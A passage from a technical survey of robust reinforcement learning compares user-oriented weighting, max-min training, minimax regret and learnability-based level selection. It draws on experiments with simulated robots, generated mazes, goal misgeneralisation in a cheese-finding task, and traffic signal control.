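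Something other than user preference must explain those differences. UOR-RL tests the policy on a regular grid at every iteration, which gives a steadier estimate than random draws. It also used different learning rates and may have trained for longer. The appendix lists 50,000 training episodes for each of the other methods and up to 1,000 iterations for UOR-RL. With 100 blocks and at least one episode per block, 1,000 iterations take at least 100,000 episodes. On Ant, UOR-RL's lead over the best other method is 918 at k = 0, 905 at k = 1 and 940 at k = 21, which is weak evidence that the weights help, because the lead hardly depends on k.

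A better test is to compare UOR-RL policies that differ only in k. You et al. did this on HalfCheetah with k = 0, 1, 5 and 21. They sorted the test episodes by return, split them into ten equal groups, and compared each group's average return between successive values of k. Raising k helped the low groups more than the high ones. This is the most direct evidence that k works as intended, although it comes from a single task.

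HalfCheetah also shows how much training noise can matter. The policies trained at k = 1 scored 3,067 at k = 1, so their plain average must be at least that high, apart from sampling error in the tests. The policies trained to maximise the plain average reached only 2,910. The k = 1 policies were therefore better even for a user who cared only about the average, though this may be luck, since the two standard deviations are 169 and 135.

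The scores at k = 21 have a different problem. You and colleagues describe them as the average return over the worst 10 per cent of trajectories, meaning individual episodes, but the theory ranks environments by their expected return. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 1,000 in every environment, and the returns of individual episodes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 300. The worst tenth of episodes would average only about 470, even though the policy performs equally well in every environment. We therefore can't tell from the published scores how much of the drop between k = 0 and k = 21 is due to harder environments rather than chance variation between episodes.

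Chance may also have affected the distribution-free version's training. If the training program drew friction and density independently for each episode, the clusters of consecutive episodes would mix easy and hard floors, which could help explain why this version trails the other at k = 21 in five of the six tasks.

### Searching for the worst friction

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduced M2TD3, which, unlike these methods, searches for the single worst environment. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic, a network that predicts the return after each action. In M2TD3, the critic also receives the environment parameter as an input. The training program can therefore adjust the parameter in the direction that lowers the predicted return while it adjusts the policy to raise it.

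The predicted return can have several low points, and a search that settles in one may miss a lower one. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates for the worst parameter. It replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In a task where a cart balances a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Adjusting the policy and the parameter simultaneously, in small steps, also avoids an instability in the older adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, which improves the policy and the adversary in turn. Tanabe and colleagues illustrate it with a simple function:

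f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

The policy chooses x to raise f, and the adversary chooses y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If the two sides take turns making their best replies, x becomes (α/2)y and then y becomes −(α/2)x. With α = 3 and a start at y = 1, the values are x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.4, y = 5.1, and they keep moving further from the equilibrium. If both sides take small steps at the same time, x and y spiral in towards zero.

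They tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks with one to three varying parameters. Each parameter took ten equally spaced values, giving up to 1,000 test environments per task, and they ran each policy 30 times in every environment. They averaged the 30 returns before taking the minimum, so a single unlucky episode had little effect on the worst-case score. The ranges were much wider than those of You and colleagues. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that reuses these ranges, lists frictions from 0.1 to 4.0 for the two-legged walker, compared with the usual value of 0.7.

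M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation in 13 of the 19 tasks, but domain randomisation had a higher average return, also in 13. In the Ant task with varying torso and leg mass, M2TD3's worst case was 4,130 against 1,640 for domain randomisation, and its average was 5,440 against 6,320. In the Walker task with varying friction, M2TD3 was slightly ahead on the average too, by 3,700 to 3,590, so training for the worst case doesn't always lower the average.

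Two tasks used a smaller range of environments, and domain randomisation outperformed M2TD3 on both, even in the worst case. On HalfCheetah its worst return was 6,760, while M2TD3's was 5,270. An exact max-min solution could not have a lower worst return than domain randomisation, so the gap of about 1,500 shows that M2TD3's training did not find that solution. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when performance varies little across the range, raising the average also raises the minimum, and the average is easier to optimise. Domain randomisation is therefore the better method to try first when the range is narrow, even if only the worst case matters.

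Tanabe and colleagues also tested whether an adversary that acts at every step is too strong when the parameter stays constant. They compared M3DDPG, a method originally designed for tasks with several learning policies, with a version of their own method. Both are built on the DDPG algorithm, but M3DDPG assumes the worst parameter at each step, while their version holds the parameter constant within an episode. The constant-parameter version had the higher worst-case return in 17 of the 19 tasks. On HalfCheetah with varying friction, its worst return was 2,240, against −130 for M3DDPG. The theoretical objection to per-step adversaries therefore matters in practice, at least for robots whose friction and mass don't change while they run.

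### The average and the worst case pull apart

Zouitine and colleagues repeated the comparison on the five hardest sets, each with three varying parameters, using ten seeds per method. All methods used TD3 as their base algorithm. The scores below are averaged over the five tasks and scaled so that TD3 trained in one standard environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

| Method | Worst case | Average |
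|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversarial forces (Pinto and colleagues) | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversarial actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Training in one environment | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training with adversarial forces gave better worst-case performance than ordinary training but a lower average. Training with adversarial actions, where an opponent mixes its own commands into the policy's, did worse than ordinary training on both measures, so preparing for this kind of disturbance gave no protection against changes in mass and friction.

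The normalised scores hide large differences between tasks. On Ant, M2TD3's worst return was 2,323 and domain randomisation's was 20, while their average returns were 5,577 and 7,501. A user who chose M2TD3 would give up about 1,900 points on average to gain about 2,300 in the worst of 1,000 environments. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the worst returns were about 71,900 and 64,900, but the standard deviations were 24,000 and 30,000, so the difference is weak evidence of a better worst case.

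An intermediate preference is needed for the Ant results, but users can't apply one because the published scores include only the average (k = 0) and the minimum (the limit as k grows). With 1,000 equally likely environments, the worst one receives only about 2 per cent of the weight at k = 21, so the choice between the two policies at k = 5 or k = 21 depends on the returns in the other bad environments. If experimenters published the return in every test environment, readers could compute the score for any k.

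The absolute returns also vary between laboratories. In the Ant task with three varying masses, Tanabe and colleagues reported a worst return of about 100 for M2TD3 after five million training steps. Zouitine and colleagues used the same published code and number of steps and got 2,323. M2TD3 beat domain randomisation on the worst case both times, so the ranking was more consistent than the returns. A worst-case return from one paper is therefore a poor predictor of what a new training run will achieve.

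### More kinds of disturbance

Robots face disturbances other than changes in friction and mass. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks. It can disturb what the policy observes, the reward it receives, the action it takes or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random noise, deliberate attacks, changes to the robot's body or outside events such as wind.

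PPO's performance on HalfCheetah fell quickly as noise in the observations or actions increased, and it fell most when the noise appeared only in testing. The performance of OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, declined markedly on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when torso and foot lengths varied. Part of the decline on Hopper may be simply because a shorter foot makes hopping harder for any policy.

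In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave a large language model the current state, the current reward and a description of the task, and had it produce false observations for the policy. These attacks hurt PPO on Ant more than uniform random noise from the same range. Attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500 steps.

Many of these tests apply the same kind of disturbance during training and testing. They measure how well a method learns under that disturbance, so a good result doesn't mean the policy would cope with a disturbance it wasn't trained on.

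### Beyond the training range

*RobustRLlib* (2026), the largest comparison so far, separates training from testing more clearly. Chen, Hu and colleagues collected 17 robust algorithms in one software library and evaluated policies in 273 perturbation settings. In their main experiment, they tested 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms in 220 settings across locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. They trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the final policy in nearly all cases, and ran it for 20 episodes per setting.

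The settings fall into four levels by distance from the standard environment. For the walking and running robots, gravity, body dimensions and motor strength differ from their standard values by 10 per cent at the first level and 40 per cent at the fourth. Most of the algorithms trained only in the standard environment. Domain randomisation, as used here, trained on values within 10 per cent of the standard ones, so for these robots it had to extrapolate at every level after the first.

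Scores are scaled so that 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 is a high reference return, such as an expert's. The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones at every level of distance. Their average lead was 10.3 points at the first level and shrank to its smallest, 5.1 points, at the fourth, where both groups' scores had fallen.

Many robust algorithms add a mechanism to an existing learning algorithm, and part of their lead comes from starting with a better one. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust algorithm with the algorithm it builds on where they could. In this comparison, the gain for methods that train in deliberately altered environments, such as domain randomisation, falls from 9.6 points to 6.6 (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6). For methods that learn from a fixed dataset with the help of a generative model, it falls from 9.8 points to 2.5,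 and the interval includes zero.

ATLA, which trains a policy against an opponent that falsifies its observations, also trained for longer than its base algorithm, PPO (about five million steps versus two million). Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the extra training.

These scores are averages over settings, with no probabilities attached and no separate score for the worst setting. A max-min designer therefore can't use them to find which method has the highest minimum. The library also doesn't include UOR-RL, EPOpt or MRPO, so it provides no new evidence on user-oriented weighting.

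### Which disturbance a method defends against

A robust method usually targets one kind of disturbance. Chen and colleagues used 44 further settings on Hopper to test whether methods are strongest against the kind they target. Domain randomisation, which targets changes in physics, performed best under those changes and also under delayed actions. A variant of ATLA, which targets disturbed observations, performed best under both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Among methods that learn from fixed data, the best performer varied with the kind of disturbance. A method's stated target is therefore an unreliable guide to its strengths, and the ranking of methods may change with the task.

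Chen and colleagues exposed the best-performing online method and the best-performing method for fixed data to several disturbances at once, such as altered masses, random pushes, noisy motors and delays. On Hopper and on an arm that pushes objects, both methods fell below half of their normal scores, and the combination was worse than any single disturbance. Among single disturbances, changes in physics did the most damage in both tasks. Delay was the second most damaging for Hopper and lowered its score by about two-thirds, since a late correction can make it fall. For the arm, the second most damaging change was moving the goal.

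If the uncertainty set or environment distribution p covers friction and mass but not delay, neither a max-min method nor a user-oriented one will account for variation in delay, however cautious the user is.

A policy can also earn a high return while causing damage that the reward doesn't measure. In a simulated drawer-opening task, two policies each succeeded about 99.6 per cent of the time under altered friction, mass, damping and delay. The policy trained with domain randomisation exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the one trained with SPiDR, a method that adds a safety constraint, stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes. If joint strain matters, the reward or a separate constraint has to include it, because no choice of k can make up for leaving it out.

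Chen and colleagues also compared some of their simulated disturbances with a physical two-armed robot, on which they measured an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and an error of 0.020 radians in the motor commands. Both match the second of their four disturbance levels, so the two harder levels exceed what they measured on the robot. They then tested, in simulation, a camera-based policy learned from human demonstrations. It kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by 13 per cent, whereas a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. An uncertainty set containing every image within some distance of the original would include the harmful blur at a much smaller radius than the nearly harmless change in brightness, so the radius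 would be a poor measure of how hard the test is.

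## Experiments: generated levels held out from training

Moving one wall in a maze can close the only route to the goal, so a policy can't interpolate between training levels as it can between friction values. Programs can generate a practically unlimited number of mazes, so experimenters can test a policy on thousands of levels it never trained on and examine the levels where it does worst.

### Searching for mazes that defeat a good policy

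In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied policies that must find a goal in a three-dimensional maze, seen in first person. A program generates the mazes, and such policies had reached human-level performance on average across them. Instead of drawing mazes at random, the researchers then optimised the structure of the maze to make a policy fail. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe the search as derivative-free optimisation, because it lowers the policy's expected reward using only measured results, without a gradient.

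The search found mazes in which the policies almost never reached the goal. Random sampling hardly ever produces such mazes, so an ordinary test set would have missed them. The mazes were also surprisingly simple, and Kohli and colleagues report that the policies kept failing even with many of the walls removed.

Many of the failures transferred to other policies, even ones with very different network architectures, so retraining on one policy's failures may also help the next policy. Failures that several policies share are more likely to come from a common feature of the training mazes, which a designer can change.

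The search doesn't measure how often the generator produces such mazes. If only one maze in a million is of this kind, they have almost no effect on the user-oriented score at any realistic k, but a single one can determine the max-min score. Which score describes the policy better depends on where it will run, since a simple layout that is rare in training could be common in real buildings. Everett, Cobb and colleagues argue in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* that average performance over generated environments is not enough to judge a policy, because the range of possible settings is so large.

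Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a directed search can reduce the testing needed to find a failure. In their driving task, a program generates a racetrack, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. In their other task, a simulated humanoid has to stay standing from a random starting posture. They tested five policies in each task and reported the median number of episodes before the first failure.

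| Task | Random testing | Directed search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

At a failure rate of one in 110,000, about 330,000 random tests are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more than the 300,000 episodes the humanoid policy trained for.

Their search relies on a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished policy fails too rarely to train this network, so Uesato and colleagues trained it on the failures of earlier versions of the policy, which fell much more often. The search draws many starting conditions, runs the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. The method assumes that the finished policy fails in situations similar, but not necessarily identical, to those in which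 its earlier versions failed. Rerunning the starting postures that had caused falls in training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with 33 for the search.

The same network can help estimate how often the policy fails, which a user-oriented score requires. The tester draws risky levels more often than they normally occur, then gives each failure on them a smaller weight to compensate. The variance is lowest when the tester selects each level in proportion to its usual probability times the square root of its failure probability. Suppose 1 per cent of tracks cause a crash in 16 per cent of runs and the rest cause one in 10,000 runs. The square roots are 0.4 and 0.01, so the dangerous tracks make up about 29 per cent of the tests instead of 1 per cent, and each crash on them has a weight of about 0.035. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still right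 on average as long as every track that can cause a crash has some chance of being selected.

### Unsolvable levels and minimax regret

A generator that places walls at random will sometimes seal off the goal. Every policy then earns the lowest possible return in that maze, so the minimum over all mazes is the same however good the policy is, and max-min training has nothing to improve. An adversary that designs levels and is rewarded when the policy fails can succeed by walling off the goal. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, note that worst-case methods often generate unsolvable levels for this reason.

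Regret removes the problem by comparing the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same level:

regret(π, p) = max over π′ of J(π′, p) − J(π, p)

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of [ max over p of regret(π, p) ]

Take a sealed maze, where the highest possible return is 0, and an open one, where it is 100.

| | Return in sealed maze | Return in open maze | Lowest return | Highest regret |
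|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Policy B | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Both policies have a regret of 0 in the sealed maze, so that maze does not affect the comparison under minimax regret. The two policies tie under max-min, but A is better under minimax regret.

Minimax regret can also disagree with max-min when every level is solvable. Suppose the best possible returns are 100 in an easy maze and 20 in a hard one. Policy C earns 60 and 20, and policy D earns 75 and 5. C has the better worst return, 20 against 5, but D has the lower maximum regret, 25 against 40. Regret measures only avoidable loss, and a user may care about the total loss. If a return of 5 means that the robot has damaged itself, the user should not accept D merely because the best possible return in the hard maze is only 20.

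It has another weakness when the policy can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the entrance, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a wrong turn ends the episode. The best a policy can do is turn each way half the time, which leaves a regret of half the reward in both mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret may keep returning to this pair, even though further training won't help, and neglect mazes with a smaller regret that the policy could still reduce.

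Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) describes a training method based on regret. One program designs mazes, and two policies try to solve them. The designer's reward is the amount by which the second policy outperforms the first, so it gets no reward for a sealed maze and has to find solvable mazes that the first policy hasn't mastered. During training, the policies solved mazes with increasingly long shortest paths, which did not happen with a purely adversarial designer or with domain randomisation.

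The second policy stands in for the best possible one, which is unknown in most tasks. Later methods estimate regret from training data instead. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the highest return the policy has earned in a level minus the return the critic network currently predicts. Another, positive value loss, measures how far returns exceed the critic's predictions. Both can be badly wrong. For example, if the policy has never reached the goal in a solvable maze and the critic correctly predicts failure, MaxMC gives a regret of about zero even though the true regret is as large as possible.

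### What regret estimates select

Rutherford and colleagues examined two methods that use these estimates. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each one, and stores the high-scoring ones for further training. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random edits to high-scoring levels. In principle, both should concentrate training on levels where the policy can still improve a lot.

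The main test task was JaxNav, in which a simulated robot has to cross an 11-by-11-metre map without hitting a wall. It has a laser range-finder with a reach of 6 metres, and it knows the direction of the goal but has no map. Rutherford and colleagues compared the regret estimates with a simpler quantity called learnability. If the policy solves a level with probability p (here a success rate, not the environment parameter), then

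learnability = p × (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Here p can be read as the chance of a successful episode to learn from, and 1 − p as the room for improvement. The formula also follows from assuming that a single adjustable number z determines success through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z then raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so training has the greatest effect on levels where the success rate is near 50 per cent.

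On 2,500 levels spread evenly over the range of success rates, MaxMC had no correlation with learnability, and positive value loss had only a weak one. The levels that the methods stored during training were no better:

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PLR's store, with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| PLR's store, with positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| ACCEL's store, with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
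| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

PLR and ACCEL were thus training the policy mostly on levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is the critic, which predicts returns poorly because the robot observes only part of its surroundings.

The paper's own method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), does not use the critic to choose levels. In JaxNav, it periodically runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, and trains on those until the next selection. This excludes sealed mazes because their success rate is zero. It also excludes solvable mazes that the policy has never solved, but these can enter later if the policy improves enough to solve them occasionally.

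The figures for random levels also suggest a difficulty for user-oriented training. An average success rate of 69 per cent with a learnability of only 0.01 implies that the policy nearly always fails on about three levels in ten and nearly always succeeds on the rest. A program that chose training levels in proportion to their rank weights would take 51 per cent of them from the failing levels at k = 1 and 99.96 per cent at k = 21. Sealed mazes don't change which of two policies has the higher user-oriented score, but they can use up nearly all the training. A designer who wants to train with a large k should remove them first. This is easy in a grid, where a path-finding program can check each maze, but much harder in tasks where nobody can compute whether a solution exists.

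### Each policy's own worst levels

The usual test for such methods is a small set of mazes that researchers draw by hand. Rutherford and colleagues object that these are arbitrary and say little about the worst case. They propose to measure the worst-α average over new levels, in four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure that all of them are solvable.
2. Run the policy for ten episodes in each level.
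3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again in the selected levels and report the average success rate from these new episodes only.

The last step matters a lot. Suppose a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time in every level. Over ten episodes in each of 10,000 levels, it will do badly in some levels by chance, and its average success rate in the worst 1 per cent will be about 58 per cent. Running new episodes in those same levels brings the figure back to 90 per cent. When levels do differ in difficulty, the reported average still tends to be slightly too high, because a selection based on ten episodes will miss some of the truly worst levels.

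This protocol scores each policy on its own worst levels, as in user-oriented robustness, so two policies that both score 40 per cent at α = 1 per cent may be failing in completely different mazes.

In single-robot JaxNav, with ten training runs per method, all the methods did about equally well at α = 100 per cent, the average over all solvable levels. SFL was clearly ahead over a wide range of smaller values of α. Someone who saw only the average would have concluded that the choice of training levels hardly mattered. Two policies can have similar averages but differ widely on their worst levels. For example, if both always solve 95 per cent of levels, and on the rest one succeeds in 60 per cent of attempts and the other in 20 per cent, their overall averages are 98 and 96 per cent, but their scores at α = 5 per cent are 60 and 20 per cent.

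Results were similar on Minigrid, a simpler maze task on a grid. Most methods performed about equally on the hand-drawn mazes, but SFL was significantly better on the worst random ones. When Minigrid levels had at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods were nearly equal even on the worst levels. Choosing levels carefully helps when the generator produces hard ones often enough.

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself is at fault or only the estimates of it. They trained only on solvable levels and prioritised those with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to the true regret in this task. This method matched SFL. The same rule did poorly when the generator could also produce unsolvable levels, because it selected those first. These results are consistent with the theory of minimax regret, provided that hard levels can be distinguished from unsolvable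 ones.

Part of SFL's advantage comes from leaving out levels with success rates of 0 and 100 per cent. A version that treated the remaining levels alike still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, though by less than SFL did. The extra test runs added little time on this simulator, where training took 46 minutes against 42 for domain randomisation, but they could add much more on a slower one. Learnability also requires that each run either succeed or fail and that the environment have no chance events. If a coin flip decides whether a door opens, the success rate may stay at 50 per cent, and the program will keep selecting the level after the policy has learned all it can from it.

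The training and test levels in this protocol come from the same generator, so the policy is tested on new mazes of a familiar kind. The scores therefore don't show how it would perform in a building with a different style of layout. The protocol's way of reporting robustness is still the most useful among the studies covered so far. Every user-oriented score is a mixture of worst-α averages, so a reader who has the whole curve from α = 0 to 100 per cent can calculate the score for any k. At k = 1, for example, the worst-α average receives a weight of 2α, with α written as a fraction.

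### When the policy learns the wrong goal

A policy that fails in a new maze usually gets lost or runs out of time, but it can also navigate competently to the wrong place. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its skills in the new environment but behaves as if its goal were different from the one its designer intended.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study goal misgeneralisation in a task called Cheese in the Corner. A simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the proxy goal of reaching the corner works as well as the true goal of reaching the cheese. Only mazes with the cheese somewhere else distinguish the two goals, and α is the share of training levels that do. This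 α describes the training set, unlike the α in the worst-α average, which is a tail fraction of the policy's results.

The paper's first theorem concerns the average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the distinguishing share is at most ε, then some policy within ε of the best training average pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly in deployment wherever the two goals differ. For example, if 1 per cent of training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and real training runs often stop further than that from the optimum. The theorem proves that such a near-optimal policy exists, but not how likely training is to find it.

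The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum has an average return in deployment within ε of the best possible, for any mix of levels. A policy that observes the whole maze can act optimally in every maze, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in each maze, and so at most ε on average. If the policy observes only part of the maze, the bound becomes ε plus the smallest achievable maximum regret, which may no longer be zero.

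User-oriented weighting falls between the two. If no mazes are sealed, a policy that always goes to the corner and earns 1 there scores at least (1 − α)^(k+1), where α is again the distinguishing share. When α is 1 per cent, the loss is at most 0.01 at k = 0 but can reach about 0.20 at k = 21, which can give a much stronger training signal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this weighting, so the calculation shows only what the objective would reward.

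The experiments compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, PLR and ACCEL. Each regret-based method ran with two estimates of regret. One treated the highest return so far as the best possible, and the other used the true best return, computed by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with further runs at 0 and 100 per cent. The test used 256 new distinguishing levels.

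In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation produced corner-seeking policies until mazes where going to the corner brings high regret made up about 10 per cent of the generated levels. All the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares, because they selected these mazes for their high regret and trained on them far more often than the generator supplied them. In a second task, where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, domain randomisation needed only about 1 per cent. Earlier researchers had found 2 per cent sufficient in CoinRun, a platform game, so there is no universal threshold.

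Success was a matter of degree. For a fixed maze, the experimenters moved the cheese through 122 positions and mapped where the mouse still found it. The region of success grew with the distinguishing share and with better methods. Each map comes from a single training run, so its exact outline is unreliable.

Regret-based training failed in several ways. PLR can only replay levels that the generator has already produced, and at a share of 0.001 per cent the generator produces a level that distinguishes the goals only about once in 100,000 on average. ACCEL can multiply such a level by editing it, but in the main experiments its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. At a share of zero, both methods therefore trained only on mazes where the corner and the cheese coincide. The two goals have the same regret, minimum and user-oriented score on those mazes, so no weighting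 of them could separate the goals. When the experimenters let the edits move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could learn the right goal even from a share of zero, which shows that the choice of what the program may change can matter more than the choice of criterion.

The third task, Keys and Chests, showed the weakness of estimated regret. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is worthwhile. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a policy that keeps collecting keys wastes time. Such a policy rarely opens all three chests by luck. If it has never opened more than one, the estimate is based on one chest as the best possible result, and the estimated regret is zero even though the policy is missing two. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. With the exact best return, ACCEL was robust at every positive share in all three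 tasks.

These experiments assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If a designer never considered levels with cheese outside the corner and wrote a reward for reaching the corner, more training on those levels would only reinforce the mistake.

### Results by class of level

Some experiments in 2026 report performance separately for different kinds of level, which makes the causes of low scores easier to find. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) does this for a robot that navigates with a laser range-finder. It compares specialist policies, each trained on maps from a single generator, with a combined policy trained on maps from all the generators, including sparse obstacles, mazes and maps built from graphs. The combined policy had the highest average success rate. It beat the specialists on mazes and graph maps and came within 0.4 percentage points of them on the other kinds of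 map.

Mazes remained the hardest class for every policy. The combined policy ran out of time in 19.1 per cent of them, although it had trained on mazes. It had learned to avoid collisions but couldn't stay on a long detour when a wall blocked the direct path. A network without memory reacts only to the current laser reading, so it can't keep track of which corridors were dead ends. Adding memory raised success by 3.3 percentage points on average, with most of the gain coming from mazes, but it didn't help further once the robot also received directions to intermediate points on the route.

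The policy scored low on the mazes because of its design. The mazes were solvable and the policy had practised on them, so the usual explanations for a low score don't apply. Giving the robot a memory or a route planner would probably have helped more than putting more weight on mazes, whether by rank or by regret.

The classes in that experiment came from the map generators, whereas *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives them from each policy's own failures. Its method, WEDGE, works on agents that search a simulated house for an object such as a mug. A language model receives descriptions of 15 successful and 15 failed episodes and proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference, and a short program to compute it. One such feature is the fraction of the shortest route that the agent must travel before the object comes into view. WEDGE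 then compares success rates between the third of episodes with the lowest feature values and the third with the highest. It keeps the feature if the gap is large enough and earlier features don't already account for it.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning, a navigation model trained by imitation, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, had different weaknesses on the same task. Some agents struggled when the object was hard to see, and others when the route was long and blind or crossed several rooms, so no single list of difficult houses could have served as an uncertainty set for all three.

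For the weakness with the largest gap, WEDGE builds new levels by moving the object, changing the starting point or generating another layout. It runs the agent five times on each level and keeps those the agent solves two or three times. This is a rough form of learnability sampling. A level with a true success rate of 50 per cent passes the filter 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for a level with a rate of 10 or 90 per cent.

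Training on these levels improved results in generated houses more than equal amounts of training on random levels or on generally hard ones. For the imitation-trained model and Gemini, the improvement carried over to HM3D, a collection of scanned real buildings not used in the extra training. This is better evidence of generalisation than improvement on new levels from the same generator would be. The measured gaps may be overestimates, because WEDGE selects the largest of several gaps on the same episodes that suggested the features. Measuring the chosen gap again on new levels, as Rutherford and colleagues do with their worst mazes, would show how much of it is real. After a round of training, Zhang and colleagues diagnosed the agents again and found that the main weakness had sometimes moved to another class of level. A second round of training aimed at the new diagnosis improved the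 agents further.

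## Applied studies: traffic signals and language-model agents

Traffic authorities care about bad days as well as average delay, because a long queue can reach back to the previous junction and block it. For a signal controller, the environment parameter p is the demand pattern, which is the number of vehicles per hour travelling from each entrance of the network to each exit. The return falls as delays or queues grow, so the worst environment is the pattern with the longest queues.

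### One intersection with unfamiliar demand

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained policies for a simulated four-way intersection. Each policy observes the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current lights have been green, then chooses which pair of compatible signals comes next. Its reward is the negative of the total delay. The baseline is actuated control, the usual practice, in which detectors extend or end a green light according to fixed rules. The experimenters optimised the actuated timings separately for each test pattern, which gave the baseline an advantage over the policies.

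One policy was trained on a single demand pattern, A, and another on three patterns, A, B and C. On pattern A, both had average delays 11.1 to 31.7 per cent lower than actuated control on all eight movements (such as going straight on from the east). Because both policies had trained on A, these figures don't measure performance on unfamiliar demand.

Three further patterns, D, E and F, tested that. Kwesiga and colleagues measured how much patterns differ on a scale where 0 means identical.

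| Unseen pattern | Distance from A | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.60 | 0.35 | The one-pattern policy did worse than actuated control on two eastbound movements; the three-pattern policy beat it on most movements |
| E | 0.22 | 0.21 | Both policies beat actuated control on most movements and did about equally well |
| F | 0.46 | 0.35 | The three-pattern policy did much better than the one-pattern policy on the busier movements |

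The extra training patterns helped on D and F, where they brought the training set closer to the test patterns. They made little difference on E, which was already close to A. This is good evidence for training on varied demand, but weaker evidence that the policy would cope with demand unlike any it was trained on. Three test patterns are also too few to estimate how often it would fail.

The study measures worst performance in the held-out sense. Its results by movement show that, on pattern D, the three-pattern policy caused slightly longer delays than actuated control on two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour use. The intersection's average delay would hide this. The reward adds up delay over all vehicles, so a movement with 60 vehicles has a tenth of the influence of one with 600. No preference function over demand patterns can correct this weighting, because J(π, p) has already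 combined the movements. A designer who cares about those drivers has to change the reward, for example by penalising the longest wait.

### Retraining on the worst demand

In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) try to improve the worst case directly. They simulate a 3×3 grid of intersections with the street spacing of central Athens. Their uncertainty set consists of eight demand groups, each with 5,000 vehicles an hour. One comes from drone recordings of Athens traffic. The other seven are synthetic and include flows into the centre, out of it, along one axis and diagonally across the grid.

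A second learning program chooses the demand. It is a contextual bandit, which observes a situation, makes a choice and learns from the reward that follows:

1. Every ten simulated minutes, it receives the average speed and traffic density at each intersection.
2. It outputs eight weights that add up to 1, one for each demand group.
3. The simulator mixes the groups' traffic flows in those proportions for the next ten minutes.
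4. The bandit's reward is the total time that vehicles spend waiting.

The bandit therefore learns to cause congestion. Pei and colleagues trained it against an already trained signal controller, froze the bandit, and then trained the controller further on the traffic demand the bandit produced.

The bandit resembles the adversary in user-oriented robustness, except that it mixes the traffic itself instead of reweighting returns. An equal mix of a north–south rush and an east–west rush is a new demand pattern in which the signals have to serve two crossing streams, and it may be harder or easier than either rush alone. The bandit can therefore create conditions outside the original list, while the published tests use each group unmixed.

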